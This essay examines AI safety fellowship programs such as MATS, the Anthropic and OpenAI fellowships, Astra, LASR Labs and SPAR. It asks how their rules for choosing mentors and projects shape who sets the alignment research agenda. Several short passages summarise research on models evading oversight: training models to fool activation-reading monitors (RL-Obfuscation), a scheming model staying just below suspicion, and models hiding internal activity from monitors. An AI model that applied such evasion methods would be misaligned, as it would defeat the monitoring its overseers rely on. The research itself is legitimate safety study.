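# Fellowship and mentorship programs as producers of alignment research after 2024

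## What the fellowships are and how they grew after 2024

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to notice when they don't. Much of it today is experimental. Researchers train a language model to misbehave and test whether a detector catches it, look inside a network for traces of deception, or write tests for dangerous abilities. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), do some of this work. Nonprofits, universities and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) do the rest.

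Since 2024, people on short fellowships have produced a growing share of published alignment research. A fellow spends a few months on a research project under a mentor, an experienced researcher who usually supervises alongside a job elsewhere. Most fellows work outside the frontier labs, but many of their mentors work inside them, so it is hard to tell who chooses the research questions. The fellowships may have moved that choice out of the labs. They may also have given the labs more people to work on questions the labs had already picked.

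### From application to paper

MATS (originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is the best known of the fellowships. Applicants first fill in a general form, which MATS estimates takes an hour or two, and choose among broad tracks such as Empirical, Theory, or Policy & Governance. Those who pass this stage apply to particular streams, each a group of fellows who share a line of research under one mentor or team. MATS likens this step to applying to PhD supervisors. Depending on the stream, applicants may also have to do interviews or coding tests or submit writing samples, and MATS may contact their referees.

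The selective full-time programs accept around 3–10% of applicants and the part-time remote ones closer to 20%, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a personal directory that relies here on a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The acceptance rate for Anthropic's own program is about 1.6%, from more than 2,000 applications.

An applicant to MATS may get into its "megastream", a pool of mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and other groups who share one application. Fellows in the megastream spend the first week hearing mentors pitch projects and trying some of them out. Each fellow then has a project and a primary mentor, who makes the main decisions about its milestones and meets with the fellow about once a week. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager on the MATS staff, who helps when the work gets stuck. Fellows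 submit a research plan halfway through the program and give a symposium talk at the end.

The main MATS program lasts 10 to 12 weeks, so megastream fellows often finish their papers afterwards. Many finish during the extension phase, which funds another 6 to 12 months of work. In recent cohorts, MATS accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied for the extension.

One paper to come out of this route is *RL-Obfuscation*, by the fellow Rohan Gupta with Erik Jenner, which MATS lists under its winter 2025 cohort. Some safety proposals rely on monitors that read a model's internal activity as well as its text. Gupta and Jenner used reinforcement learning to train models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to evade such monitors while keeping their visible behavior the same. Monitors that judge each token (a word or piece of a word) separately were easy to evade, and a model trained to evade one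 of them could also evade others it had not been trained against. Monitors that judge the whole response remained effective.

A paper by one fellow and one co-author is about as clear a case of fellowship research as there is. The same MATS list includes *Emergent Misalignment*, a much-cited paper which found that training a model to write insecure code makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. The MATS fellow, Daniel Tan, is one of its eight authors. "A fellowship paper" can mean either kind, so any count of them depends on which kinds it includes.

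### Six programs

All the mentors in the Anthropic Fellows Program come from Anthropic, which describes the projects as empirical questions in line with its overall research priorities. The fellows are not Anthropic employees, as the company said at the launch. OpenAI (2026) announced a similar pilot, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, with its own researchers as mentors.

Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, runs the Astra fellowship. An earlier listing offered three to six months with mentors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The program now lasts five months, according to Constellation, and a later listing gave 3 May 2026 as the application deadline. All three sources are titled *Astra Fellowship*.

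In London, LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) puts participants into teams of three or four, each with a supervisor and a paper to submit by the end of the program. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, requires the least commitment, pairing people with mentors remotely and part time. It accepts undergraduates, and many successful participants had no previous research experience.

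| Program | Recent or coming round | Length | Commitment | Host and place | Size | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 19 January to 10 April 2027 | 12 weeks, with a possible 6–12 more months | Full time | Independent nonprofit; Berkeley and London | 120 fellows, 100 mentors (summer 2026) | Research project and talk, often a paper |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | January 2027 | 4 months | Full time | Anthropic | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 | Public output, such as a paper |
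| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 | Just under 5 months | Not specified | OpenAI; Berkeley or remote | Not announced | Paper, benchmark or dataset |
| Astra | Applications closed 3 May 2026 | 5 months | In person | Constellation; Berkeley | – | AI safety project |
| LASR Labs | 11 January to 9 April 2027 | 13 weeks | Full time, in person | LASR Labs; London | Teams of 3–4 | One submitted paper per team |
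| SPAR | 16 February to 16 May 2026 | 3 months | 5–20 hours a week | SPAR; remote | More than 130 projects | Joint research project |

The six programs in the table are less separate than they look. A single team at Constellation supports Astra, the Anthropic program and the OpenAI program. Staff also move between programs. Henry Sleight was an Astra fellow under Ethan Perez of Anthropic, then built up MATS's London program while working closely with MATS mentors at Anthropic, and later joined Constellation's staff. The number of programs is therefore a poor guide to the number of independent sources of ideas. These ties don't amount to common control of research topics, though, since a shared support team can run a program without choosing anyone's research question.

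### Growth since 2024

Mentored alignment research by outsiders predates the growth of fellowships after 2024. AI Safety Camp, which assembles project teams, began in 2018, and MATS took its first fellows in the winter of 2021–22. Anthropic says its researchers finished about a dozen projects with external collaborators in the year before it launched its fellowship program. Its examples include *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, on explanations that misstate why a model gave its answer, and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The program expanded these collaborations and added an application process.

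MATS had about 80 fellows and 40 mentors in winter 2025. For summer 2026 it announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest cohort so far. That raised the ratio from one mentor for every two fellows to five for every six, probably in part because co-mentoring is common in the megastream. More mentors could mean a wider spread of research agendas (connected sets of questions that someone considers worth answering, with preferred methods). It could equally mean more lab researchers with one fellow each, and the totals don't show which.

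MATS then added an autumn cohort, from 28 September to 4 December 2026, as part of a move to three cohorts a year. It has scheduled the next cohort for January 2027. Three cohorts the size of the summer 2026 one would total 360 fellows a year, though the autumn and winter cohorts may well be smaller.

Anthropic's program exceeded its original plans by the most. The launch text described a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, with onboarding in mid-March 2025. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. Placements now last four months, and the subjects have expanded to include AI security and model welfare (whether AI systems have interests that matter morally). SPAR grew from 46 projects in spring 2025, according to its call for that round, to more than 130 a year later.

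These figures can't be meaningfully added together, because SPAR counts projects, MATS counts one cohort at a time, and Anthropic counts everyone who has ever taken part. The same person can also go through more than one program. Each series is still decent evidence about its own program, and all of them rise steeply.

The MATS Residency is a newer format designed to give researchers independence. According to cleverhack, it is a salaried post of 6 to 24 months for researchers who pursue their own long-term agenda, with up to 30 residents a year. Advisors come from the labs and government institutes. Applications for winter 2027 closed only on 31 October 2026, so it will be some time before anyone can compare the residents' topics with those of ordinary fellows.

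### The launch of the OpenAI fellowship

OpenAI announced its fellowship on 6 April 2026 as a pilot to support independent safety and alignment research. Its priorities include safety evaluation, robustness, privacy-preserving methods, severe misuse, and oversight of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own). Fellows get mentoring and credits to use OpenAI's models through its programming interface, but no access to internal systems. *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (Waters, 2026) presents the program as an expansion of OpenAI's safety work outside the company.

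Others were more critical of OpenAI's fellowship. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), OpenAI announced it on social media hours after The New Yorker published an investigation of the company by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They reported that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams and had dropped safety from the list of its most significant activities in its tax filings. Farrow publicly remarked on the timing. The Next Web itself objected that the fellowship has outsiders work on safety questions "at arm's length from the company" and does nothing to restore the internal teams.

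The timing alone is weak evidence that the article prompted the program. A program with mentors, office space and an application process takes weeks to set up, so the article is very unlikely to have caused it, though it may have influenced the choice of day. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) noted that the company also released policy proposals on job losses that Monday. That fits a planned batch of announcements about as well as a hurried response.

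The complaint about substitution is stronger. OpenAI set up the superalignment team in mid-2023 with a pledge of 20% of the company's computing power over four years, and dissolved it in May 2024. It dissolved the AGI-readiness team that October. The Next Web also lists the closure of the mission alignment team in February 2026 and calls that team superalignment's successor. That description seems overstated, and the closure is weak evidence of lost research capacity. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team had seven employees, who moved to other teams, and its job was to promote the company's stated mission.

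OpenAI had not publicly answered the investigation's specific claims when The Next Web covered it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on his personal blog later that week, calling the article "incendiary" and acknowledging that fear about AI is justified. His remarks in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* do not discuss the fellowship. Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, came closest to a substantive answer during the trial of Elon Musk's suit against the company. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, an anonymous repost of press coverage, Kolter said that other teams were doing some of the dissolved teams' research, though people outside the company cannot easily check how much.

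Fellows have until the program ends in February 2027 to deliver their outputs. As of early December 2026, neither a list of fellows nor any results appear to be public. For now, the fellowship is evidence only of the terms a lab offers to outsiders.

### Five decisions and three readings

Whether outsiders replace an internal team is a separate matter from who decides what the outsiders study. And "who sets the agenda?" is too coarse a question even for that, because a fellow can be free in one respect and bound in another. Agenda-setting, the business of deciding which questions get people, money and attention, comes apart into five decisions:

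- which areas deserve work at all
- who may supervise
- which question a project asks
- how the fellow carries it out
- whether the result gets published, and who uses it

LASR Labs tells applicants that the choice of question is "often the highest-leverage" research decision. That sounds right for a single project, but across a cohort the choice of areas and supervisors may matter more, because it determines which questions are available.

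One interpretation is that fellowships have moved agenda-setting out of the frontier labs. The labs don't run MATS, LASR Labs or SPAR, which draw mentors from nonprofits, universities and government as well as from the labs. When OpenAI announced a grant to The Alignment Project, a research fund that UK AISI created, it argued that labs are well placed for work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, and said it wants to support independent research and conceptual approaches outside them. If fellows followed this division of labor, their projects would look noticeably different from the labs' own.

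One view is that fellowships are extensions of the labs, mostly using outside researchers to carry out agendas the labs choose. Anthropic comes close to describing its own program this way when it says that fellows investigate some of its "highest priority" safety questions.

On the mentor reading, which cuts across both, agendas belong to individual researchers, who keep them when they change employers. Garg makes a similar assumption in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, a post of 2 December 2026 that collects projects from four programs. Garg treats each project as a view of the agenda some senior researcher is following, and compares fellowship projects to bets. The assumption is reasonable to work from, but Garg does not test it.

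| Decision | If the independence reading is right | If the extension reading is right | If the mentor reading is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas | The mix of subjects differs from the labs' own and shifts without them | The mix follows the labs' priorities | The mix follows whoever is mentoring that year |
| Supervisors | Program staff or outside advisers choose, and many mentors work outside the labs | The labs pick the mentors, or lab staff fill most places | Personal reputation decides, and the employer matters little |
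| Question | It starts with fellows or with mentors outside the labs | Lab staff propose it from their team's plans | It continues the mentor's earlier work |
| Execution | Fellows choose their methods and can manage without a lab's resources | Fellows choose their methods within what the lab provides | Methods resemble those of the mentor's earlier papers |
| Publication and use | Fellows publish freely, and labs adopt ideas that began outside | The lab has a say over release and is the main user | Results feed the mentor's next project, even at a new employer |

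Some rows distinguish the readings better than others. Freedom over methods hardly separates independence from extension, because a contractor with a fixed assignment also gets to choose tools. A fellow's report of having had freedom is therefore weak evidence of independence unless it covers the choice of research question too. In the last row, a lab's use of a result does not by itself indicate extension, because a lab may well use a result it had no part in commissioning.

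One reading need not fit every program. Anthropic's program openly follows Anthropic's priorities, so in its choice of research areas it is an extension of the lab by design. The dispute is over programs such as MATS and Astra, where lab employees mentor alongside people from elsewhere.

The extension and mentor readings are the hardest pair to tell apart, because they look identical while a mentor stays in one job. An Anthropic researcher who proposes a project may be passing on a company priority or following a personal interest that Anthropic happens to pay for. Job changes help distinguish the two. Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI and mentors MATS fellows, previously worked on AI control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are trying to) at UK AISI and on honesty training at Anthropic, according to MATS's *Tomek Korbak, Micah Carroll*. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* describes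 another mentor who left UK AISI's control team for OpenAI's alignment team and still lists control as a main interest.

That kind of continuity supports the view that mentors set the agenda. But labs tend to hire people for the work they already do, so a lab could still steer the agenda through hiring, without interfering in any project.

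## Program rules: who chooses the research project

Steering through hiring leaves little public evidence. The rules for choosing a project are easier to study because most programs publish them for applicants. These rules mainly affect one of the five decisions, the choice of research question.

Applicants to MATS rank the streams they want to join before they have a project. Mentors rank the applicants, and MATS uses both rankings to decide on offers. Some streams also ask applicants for a research proposal. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, an unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 round, covers the 108 people who accepted a place. Forty of them (37%) joined the stream they had ranked first, and 66 (61%) joined one of their top three. Another 24 joined a stream they had ranked lower. The remaining 18 joined one they hadn't ranked, often because they hadn't submitted a list. Most fellows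 therefore work on an agenda they asked for, chosen from a set that mentors had drawn up.

### The pitch session

The pool of mentors around Anthropic has the most detailed procedure for choosing projects. At the start of the program, Anthropic runs a "Project Pitch Session", where researchers present projects they would like to supervise. Fellows have about a week to try projects out and look for reasons they might fail, then submit their preferences. They get their assignments in week two. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor, and other supervisors can join as co-mentors.

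The trial week gives fellows some influence. A project that nobody ranks highly presumably doesn't run, and a fellow who discovers in three days that a project's central experiment can't work avoids spending the summer on it. But nearly all of this influence is over projects that mentors have already devised. MATS tells applicants that fellows may pitch their own ideas, but the rule about primary mentors is hard to apply to those ideas because a fellow can't be their own mentor. Some researcher has to adopt the idea, and MATS doesn't explain how that happens. It describes the ideal fellow for this pool as "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly", so it is asking for people to carry out projects.

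The pool of researchers who pitch projects has also changed. For the summer 2026 megastream, MATS told applicants that dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other safety organizations would pitch. A MATS page from May 2026 describes the megastream and an "Anthropic Stream" in nearly identical terms. Of the two, only the Anthropic Stream appears in MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the page for the following cohort. The research areas and trial week are the same, and Anthropic still runs the session, but the page omits the sentence about dozens of researchers from several organizations. MATS's *Anthropic*, the stream's own listing, names 11 mentors, all of whom work at Anthropic.

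The other groups are still in MATS, where Redwood and OpenAI each have their own stream. The change may be mostly administrative, but it affects what a fellow can choose. In summer 2026 a fellow could hear Redwood and Anthropic pitches in the same session, spend a few days on each, and then decide. Applicants to the autumn cohort had to choose between the two organizations before seeing either one's projects. If organizations compete for fellows by having better ideas, they now do so earlier, when applicants have worse information.

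### The labs' other routes

Anthropic's own fellowship works in nearly the same way. Anthropic says that mentors pitch ideas to fellows, who "choose and shape" a project with them. Its job advertisement for the May and July 2026 cohorts lists 15 potential mentors, including nine of the 11 mentors in the MATS stream. People who apply to MATS and people who apply directly to Anthropic may therefore hear the same pitches from the same mentors. Although MATS is an independent nonprofit, its independence has little effect on which projects fellows in this stream are offered.

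Shortly before the program starts, Google DeepMind's mentors circulate a written list of project proposals, each with a primary mentor. Fellows read the relevant literature, question the mentors, and rank the projects they like, along with any teammates they would prefer. The mentors then assign people to teams to satisfy as many preferences as possible. MATS's *Google DeepMind* gives 22 sample directions, all about scheming, which means an AI system secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate. One is to study how much a scheming model could get away with if it always stopped just short of clearly suspicious behavior. The mentors have supervised many of these directions before.

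David Lindner, a Google DeepMind researcher, said in an earlier listing, MATS's *David Lindner*, that "you should not expect to work on your own research idea during MATS," though fellows could revise the projects on Lindner's list. Another Google DeepMind mentor offers about five projects and expects the fellow to own the one they pick. This mentor gives fellows a lot of freedom, nearly all of it in how they carry out the project. According to MATS, the mentor's comments on method are "suggestions / advice, not orders!", and a fellow's own project is welcome if it fits the mentor's research interests.

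Two Google DeepMind mentors in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, handle project choice differently. Arthur Conmy talks project ideas through with each fellow. He finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast. Neel Nanda, who leads the company's mechanistic interpretability team, has asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and given them a long list of suggestions. He selects partly for the ability to pick questions. His MATS listing, *Neel Nanda*, says he chooses problems by asking what stands in the way of a good outcome and then which parts of that can be studied with today's models. The listing's project-selection field is blank.

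According to MATS, most fellows in OpenAI's stream will work with one or two mentors on a project that fits the mentors' ongoing research, and the sample projects come from the mentors' current work. They range from conceptual work on the concentration of power to an automatic reviewer that approves or denies a coding agent's requests for more permissions. Sam Arnesen, one of the mentors, has recently worked on such a reviewer at OpenAI, so the mentor's agenda and the company's are the same for a fellow on that project.

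### Streams outside the labs

Mentors outside the labs follow a wider range of rules, and some of them are stricter than any lab's.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley that looks for mathematical explanations of how networks behave, pairs each fellow with a mentor. The two choose projects together, based on ARC's research goals and the fellow's preferences, and most fellows take on several. Abram Demski works on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical theory of what an agent is and when people can justifiably trust one. He begins by explaining where his research stands, asks what interests the fellow, and tries to settle on a topic by week two. MATS promises his fellows only "some flexibility" about what they pursue.

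Lee Sharkey, who develops methods for reverse-engineering networks, refuses to tell fellows which direction to take, because he thinks people do better research when the question itself motivates them. He also wants their projects to draw on SPD, his method for breaking a network into parts, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*. A mentor on another theory stream, about heuristic explanations for mathematical statements, discusses a few projects with each fellow and lets them try each one. MATS expects those fellows to be working on a single problem by the third week. This process is similar to the Anthropic trial week, but with one mentor instead of many.

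The streams that assign work outright are all run by small organizations. Asymmetric Security, a company that responds to cyberattacks, wants fellows to use its data from real incidents to build realistic tests for defensive AI. It assigns the direction and leaves fellows "significant tactical freedom". Redwood Research also assigns projects by default, though it will consider pitches. Mentors from Apollo Research, a group that tests models for scheming, run two more such streams. In one, each fellow works on part of a shared project on automated monitors for scheming agents. In the other, the mentors set the high-level direction, a "science of scheming", but said when they advertised the stream that they didn't yet know what the project would look like.

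Fellows have the most freedom to propose projects in policy and institution-building. The mentors of a stream on gradual disempowerment (people slowly losing economic and political influence to AI systems) offer three projects and ask applicants to refine one or propose their own. According to MATS's *Policy and Governance*, they expect the best work to come from fellows "pursuing their own research taste", but they must approve the resulting project. A biosecurity mentor in the autumn cohort gives fellows similar freedom on similar terms. In MATS's *Founding and Field-Building*, the investors at Halcyon give full freedom to fellows who want to build a product, but assign generalists to match people in Halcyon's contact database with companies.

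### Counting the rules

The table sorts 30 MATS streams by their stated rule for choosing projects. The streams come from listings for the summer 2026, autumn 2026 and winter 2027 cohorts, and a stream counts once even if it is shared or appears in several cohorts. "Assigned" means that the mentor sets the project or its direction. With a menu, the mentor offers several projects and the fellow picks or ranks them. The mentor and fellow decide on a negotiated project through discussion. In the fourth category, the fellow is expected to propose the project.

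| How the project is chosen | Frontier-lab mentors | Mentors known to work elsewhere | Employer not stated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Chosen from a menu | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Negotiated | 1 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| Proposed by the fellow | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| More than one of these | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 14 | 13 | 30 |

The lab column consists of the Anthropic stream, the joint Google DeepMind stream and Conmy's. It omits OpenAI's and Nanda's because their listings state no rule. Three streams are too few for percentages, and counting streams understates the labs' weight because the Anthropic stream has 11 mentors and OpenAI's tentative list has 18, while Demski's stream has one. Eight of the 13 streams with no stated employer concern policy, biosecurity or new institutions, so their mentors probably work outside the labs. The other five are technical, and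 some could well belong to lab staff.

The "negotiated" row is the least reliable. Several mentors use almost the same words, "will talk through project ideas with scholar", which looks like an option on a form and doesn't show who brings the ideas. Some entries were also hard to classify. For example, the Future of Life Foundation's mentor asks for proposals "if you have them" and then spends a week or two revising them with the fellow. That stream is in the fourth row, but it could as easily be in the third.

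Even so, all four streams that assign projects belong to organizations outside the frontier labs, which is evidence against one simple version of the extension reading, in which lab mentors assign projects and other mentors let fellows choose. The kind of research seems to matter more than the mentor's employer. Ten of the 30 streams are on the empirical track, where fellows run experiments on models. Four of those ten assign the project, three offer a menu, three negotiate, and none requires the fellow to bring the question. No stream in theory, policy or biosecurity assigns the project. A plausible reason is that a ten-week experiment needs working code and a well-defined first step, which a mentor can prepare in advance and a newcomer usually can't.

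The view that these programs extend the labs' own research doesn't depend on lab mentors being stricter. If Anthropic staff write every project on the list, Anthropic sets the research questions even though fellows choose among them. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind streams start with projects written by their own researchers, and OpenAI's stream asks for work that fits what its researchers already do. The view that the programs produce independent research is supported by the rest of MATS, where most questions come from mentors outside the labs. Technical research projects almost never start with a fellow's own question.

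### LASR Labs and SPAR

LASR Labs has a more structured selection process. In "week 0", participants study and criticize a handful of projects with help from staff, who want them to learn how to judge which research is worth doing. Participants then state their preferences, and LASR matches them into teams. They are still choosing among projects offered by supervisors, whom LASR has tended to recruit from Google DeepMind, UK AISI and leading British universities. For summer 2026, LASR took applications before announcing the supervisors, so applicants committed without knowing whose projects they would be choosing from.

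SPAR has the clearest rule. Mentors propose projects, and applicants apply to a specific one. The mentor writes the application questions, decides whom to accept, and can turn everyone down. SPAR invites mentors to "advance your research agenda" and says mentees move the mentor's project forward. Senior researchers can propose anything within SPAR's subject areas, while junior graduate students and MATS fellows who want to mentor must stay close to their existing research. That requirement almost guarantees that the junior mentors' projects will resemble their earlier work, as the mentor reading predicts.

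SPAR has the widest range of mentors. For spring 2026 it listed 137 projects, with mentors from the University of California, Berkeley, MIT, UK AISI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and many smaller groups, and the occasional lab researcher such as Rishub Jain of Google DeepMind. Some of the research questions would be unusual for a lab's safety team, such as what evidence a government would need to trace an engineered pathogen, or how one country might sabotage another's AI development. SPAR mentees have almost no formal say over the research question, but the labs have little say over it either. A program can give its fellows little freedom to choose their research and still have an agenda that is largely independent of the labs, or the reverse.

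### The Anthropic Residency

The most explicit statement about the value of choosing questions comes from the Anthropic Residency, a program for much more senior people. Anthropic had opened applications by 4 November 2026, when cleverhack added the residency to a directory of programs, with a deadline of 22 November. The residency lasts six weeks to six months and is open to professors in quantitative fields, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI safety. They need no background in machine learning. It pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year.

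Anthropic says it is recruiting senior people from other fields because they often already have "the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing", which becomes more valuable as models improve. But under the program described in the same announcement, they will work on problems outlined by Anthropic researchers and matched to their interests and background. The potential mentors include Ethan Perez, Sara Price and Samuel Marks, who all also supervise in Anthropic's MATS stream.

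Anthropic pays residents for their judgment about what is worth doing, but its own staff decide what residents work on during the placement. These two facts may conflict less than they seem to. A physicist who has never trained a model needs somewhere to start, and an outlined problem leaves more open than a finished project plan. Anthropic also hopes that residents will go on to full-time AI research there or elsewhere, where they may well set agendas.

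Anthropic's remark also matters for the fellowships, because if models take over more of the coding and experimenting, deciding what to study becomes a larger share of the human contribution. Under a rule that has the mentor choose the question and the fellow carry out the work, the mentor's share of that contribution would then grow even if the rule stayed the same.

The MATS Residency, which opened for applications in August 2026, expects residents to supply their own research problems, whereas Anthropic brings in people from outside the field and gives them problems to work on. MATS asks for applicants with a substantial body of work and says its support is meant to preserve their "intellectual ownership and research independence". One of the residency's three tracks is for people who want to start a research agenda or an organization, and excludes anyone who wants to join or extend an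 existing agenda. Another offers researchers a two-year staff post in which to develop their own agenda.

### Publication terms

A lab could also steer research once the work is done, by holding back a paper it dislikes. Few terms on this are public. Anthropic's job advertisement and the descriptions that MATS, LASR Labs and SPAR give applicants include no right to review or block a paper and no confidentiality clause. This is weak evidence that researchers are free to publish, since such terms are normally in contracts, which the programs don't advertise.

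The programs' stated policies mostly favor releasing the research. Anthropic's fellows aim for a public output and mainly use open-source models and publicly available interfaces, so a typical project contains few company secrets. LASR teams must submit their paper as a preprint or to a workshop or conference.

Control over publication is more likely to be a problem in projects that depend on an organization's private data. Some of OpenAI's sample projects for MATS use production data (records from systems in real use) to build tests for monitors, and Asymmetric Security's benchmarks would rest on incidents that aren't public. In both cases, the organization supplying the data would almost certainly want to check the results before they are published. The expected outputs of the OpenAI stream also include production-quality tooling as an alternative to a paper, and the company could use such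 a tool even if it were never published. None of this shows that a lab has ever held back a fellow's results.

### After the project is chosen

All these rules describe the first week or two. MATS expects fellows to become more independent during the program. According to its guide for applicants, they revise a research plan and gradually sharpen their questions. Mentors differ a lot in how much they intervene. When MATS advertised the summer 2025 cohort, it listed "influence on project choices" first among the ways mentors vary.

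Fellows can gain freedom later even when a strict rule sets their project at the start. The Apollo stream on monitors assigns every fellow a piece of one project, but its mentor hopes that after a few weeks a fellow will understand the work better than the mentor does and have "a clear vision for where it should be heading", according to MATS. Fellows can also have less freedom than the rules suggest. Even when projects are negotiated, a fellow who hopes to be hired by the mentor's team has a good reason to drop a personal idea and take the one the mentor seems keenest on.

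The rules also don't show where a mentor found the idea. For SPAR's spring 2026 round, two Berkeley researchers proposed a detector for the kinds of misbehavior Anthropic described in its research on agentic misalignment (AI agents acting against the people they work for). Maxime Riché and Daniel Tan of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit, wanted to look for faults in inoculation prompting, a training technique that Anthropic uses to limit the side effects when a model learns to cheat on its tasks. Under SPAR's rules, both questions came from outside the labs, even though each started from something a lab had published or put to use.

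Rohan Gupta also had a project on the list. As a MATS fellow working under a mentor, he had trained models to evade monitors that read their internal activity. Now an independent mentor, he was looking for mentees to work on largely the same question by testing how well models can hide this activity from such monitors.

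## Who is chosen to mentor and which subjects that favours

Mentors like Gupta supply most of the questions, so whoever selects mentors has a lot of influence over what fellows study, possibly more than the rules for choosing a project do. MATS has described in unusual detail how it selects its mentors.

### The chain of trust

MATS calls its system a "chain of trust". Staff pick advisors, advisors rate prospective mentors, mentors pick fellows, and fellows often pick their projects, usually from a set that mentors have prepared. Staff oversee every step. MATS says it wants to make reasonable decisions about research even in fields where its staff aren't experts, and to let funders and collaborators see how it makes them.

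In its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS listed its mentor selection advisory board among the main changes it planned, along with a shift in research focus and more support for governance mentoring.

For the winter 2024–25 round of MATS, 87 people applied to mentor, and together they asked for about 223 fellows. MATS expected to take 80 fellows. Even if every mentor applicant had been excellent, MATS would have had to turn many away or give most of them far fewer fellows than they asked for.

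To find advisors, MATS staff listed about 100 candidates and invited about 30 of them, of whom 12 were available. The 12 came from AI safety nonprofits, the labs' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers. MATS had aimed for a range of perspectives, but the final mix depended partly on who had time.

Each advisor could score an applicant from 1 to 10, recommend a minimum and an ideal number of fellows, state their confidence, declare a conflict of interest and add notes. Most advisors reviewed only applicants in fields they knew. The median applicant received four reviews, and everyone except one late applicant received at least three. With only four reviews, one advisor who marks an applicant down by four points lowers the average by one point, which is half the distance between the two cutoffs MATS used.

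As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted every applicant with an average rating of 7 or more. It also accepted some rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly because it suspected that its sample of advisors was biased. For certain neglected fields, staff paid particular attention to specialists' ratings. They chose the cutoffs partly to fill about 80 places, so a 7 wouldn't necessarily be enough in another round.

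Advisors' ratings and recommendations also affected how many fellows each mentor got. For returning mentors, staff added ratings from research managers and earlier fellows. When some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them, staff offered the spare places to other mentors and to people on the waiting list. The cohort ended up with 77 fellows.

MATS also accepted one person who applied after it had expected to finalize the numbers, because that person was very prominent in the field. This is only one case, but it fits the interpretation that personal reputation decides who supervises.

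### Acceptance rates by subject

MATS sorted mentor applicants into five tracks. The agency track covers research on how ideal agents would behave and interact, including cooperative AI and agent foundations. The acceptance rates below come from MATS's counts of applicants and acceptances.

| Track | Applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
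| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| Total | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 | 2.0 |

The track figures add up to 86, one short of the 87 applications. Applicants in oversight and control were about twice as likely to get in as applicants in interpretability.

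MATS notes the low rate for interpretability but doesn't explain it. The shift in research focus it had planned after the winter 2023–24 cohort may have contributed. The places it reserved for diversity may also have contributed, because interpretability already had the most applicants, so someone who averages 6 there adds less variety than someone who averages 6 in agent foundations.

Applicants in the agency track did better than those in interpretability, though only three of the 12 advisors worked on cooperative AI, agent foundations or value alignment. Six worked on interpretability, as many as worked on control and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), so a shortage of sympathetic advisors probably doesn't explain the difference. Interpretability specialists may judge their own field more harshly, or the field may have attracted more inexperienced applicants. Average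 scores for each track would help to distinguish these explanations, but MATS's account doesn't include them.

The gap could also be due to chance. A chi-square test comparing interpretability with the other four tracks combined gives a p-value of about 0.08. If the track made no difference, a gap this large would still appear in about one round in 12.

Selection changed the mix of subjects less than one might expect from the acceptance rates, moving about five of the 38 places from one track to another. If MATS had accepted applicants in every track at the overall rate of 44%, it would have had about 11 interpretability mentors instead of 7, 8 in oversight and control instead of 11, and 6 in evaluations instead of 8. The mix depended more on who applied, which depends on who has the time, the interest and an employer who permits it.

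Interpretability had 28% of the applicants but only 18% of the mentors. Its share of the fellows was higher, at 23%, because its mentors had more fellows each than mentors in any other track. Governance had 16% of the mentors but only 10% of the fellows, even though MATS had planned to do more for governance mentoring.

Each choice of mentor also came to affect more fellows. The median fellow shared a mentor with one other fellow in summer 2024 and with two others in winter 2024–25.

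The acceptance rates are decent evidence that MATS favored research on testing and containing models over research on understanding them, but poor evidence that it favored the labs. Labs have an obvious use for control and evaluations, the subjects that did best, because they have to test and monitor the models they release. But both subjects are also well established outside the labs, for example at Redwood Research for control and Apollo Research for evaluations.

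MATS was slightly less selective about mentors in the next round, summer 2025, which had 98 fellows. It had 115 prospective mentors and ended up with 57, an acceptance rate of about 50% if all 57 came through the application process. By autumn 2026 MATS had reorganized its tracks. The Empirical track, which MATS describes as its largest, now includes control, evaluations, interpretability and scalable oversight (ways to supervise models on tasks that people can't easily check). Because interpretability and control now share a track, acceptance rates by track would no longer show how the two compare.

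### The advisors and the argument over their names

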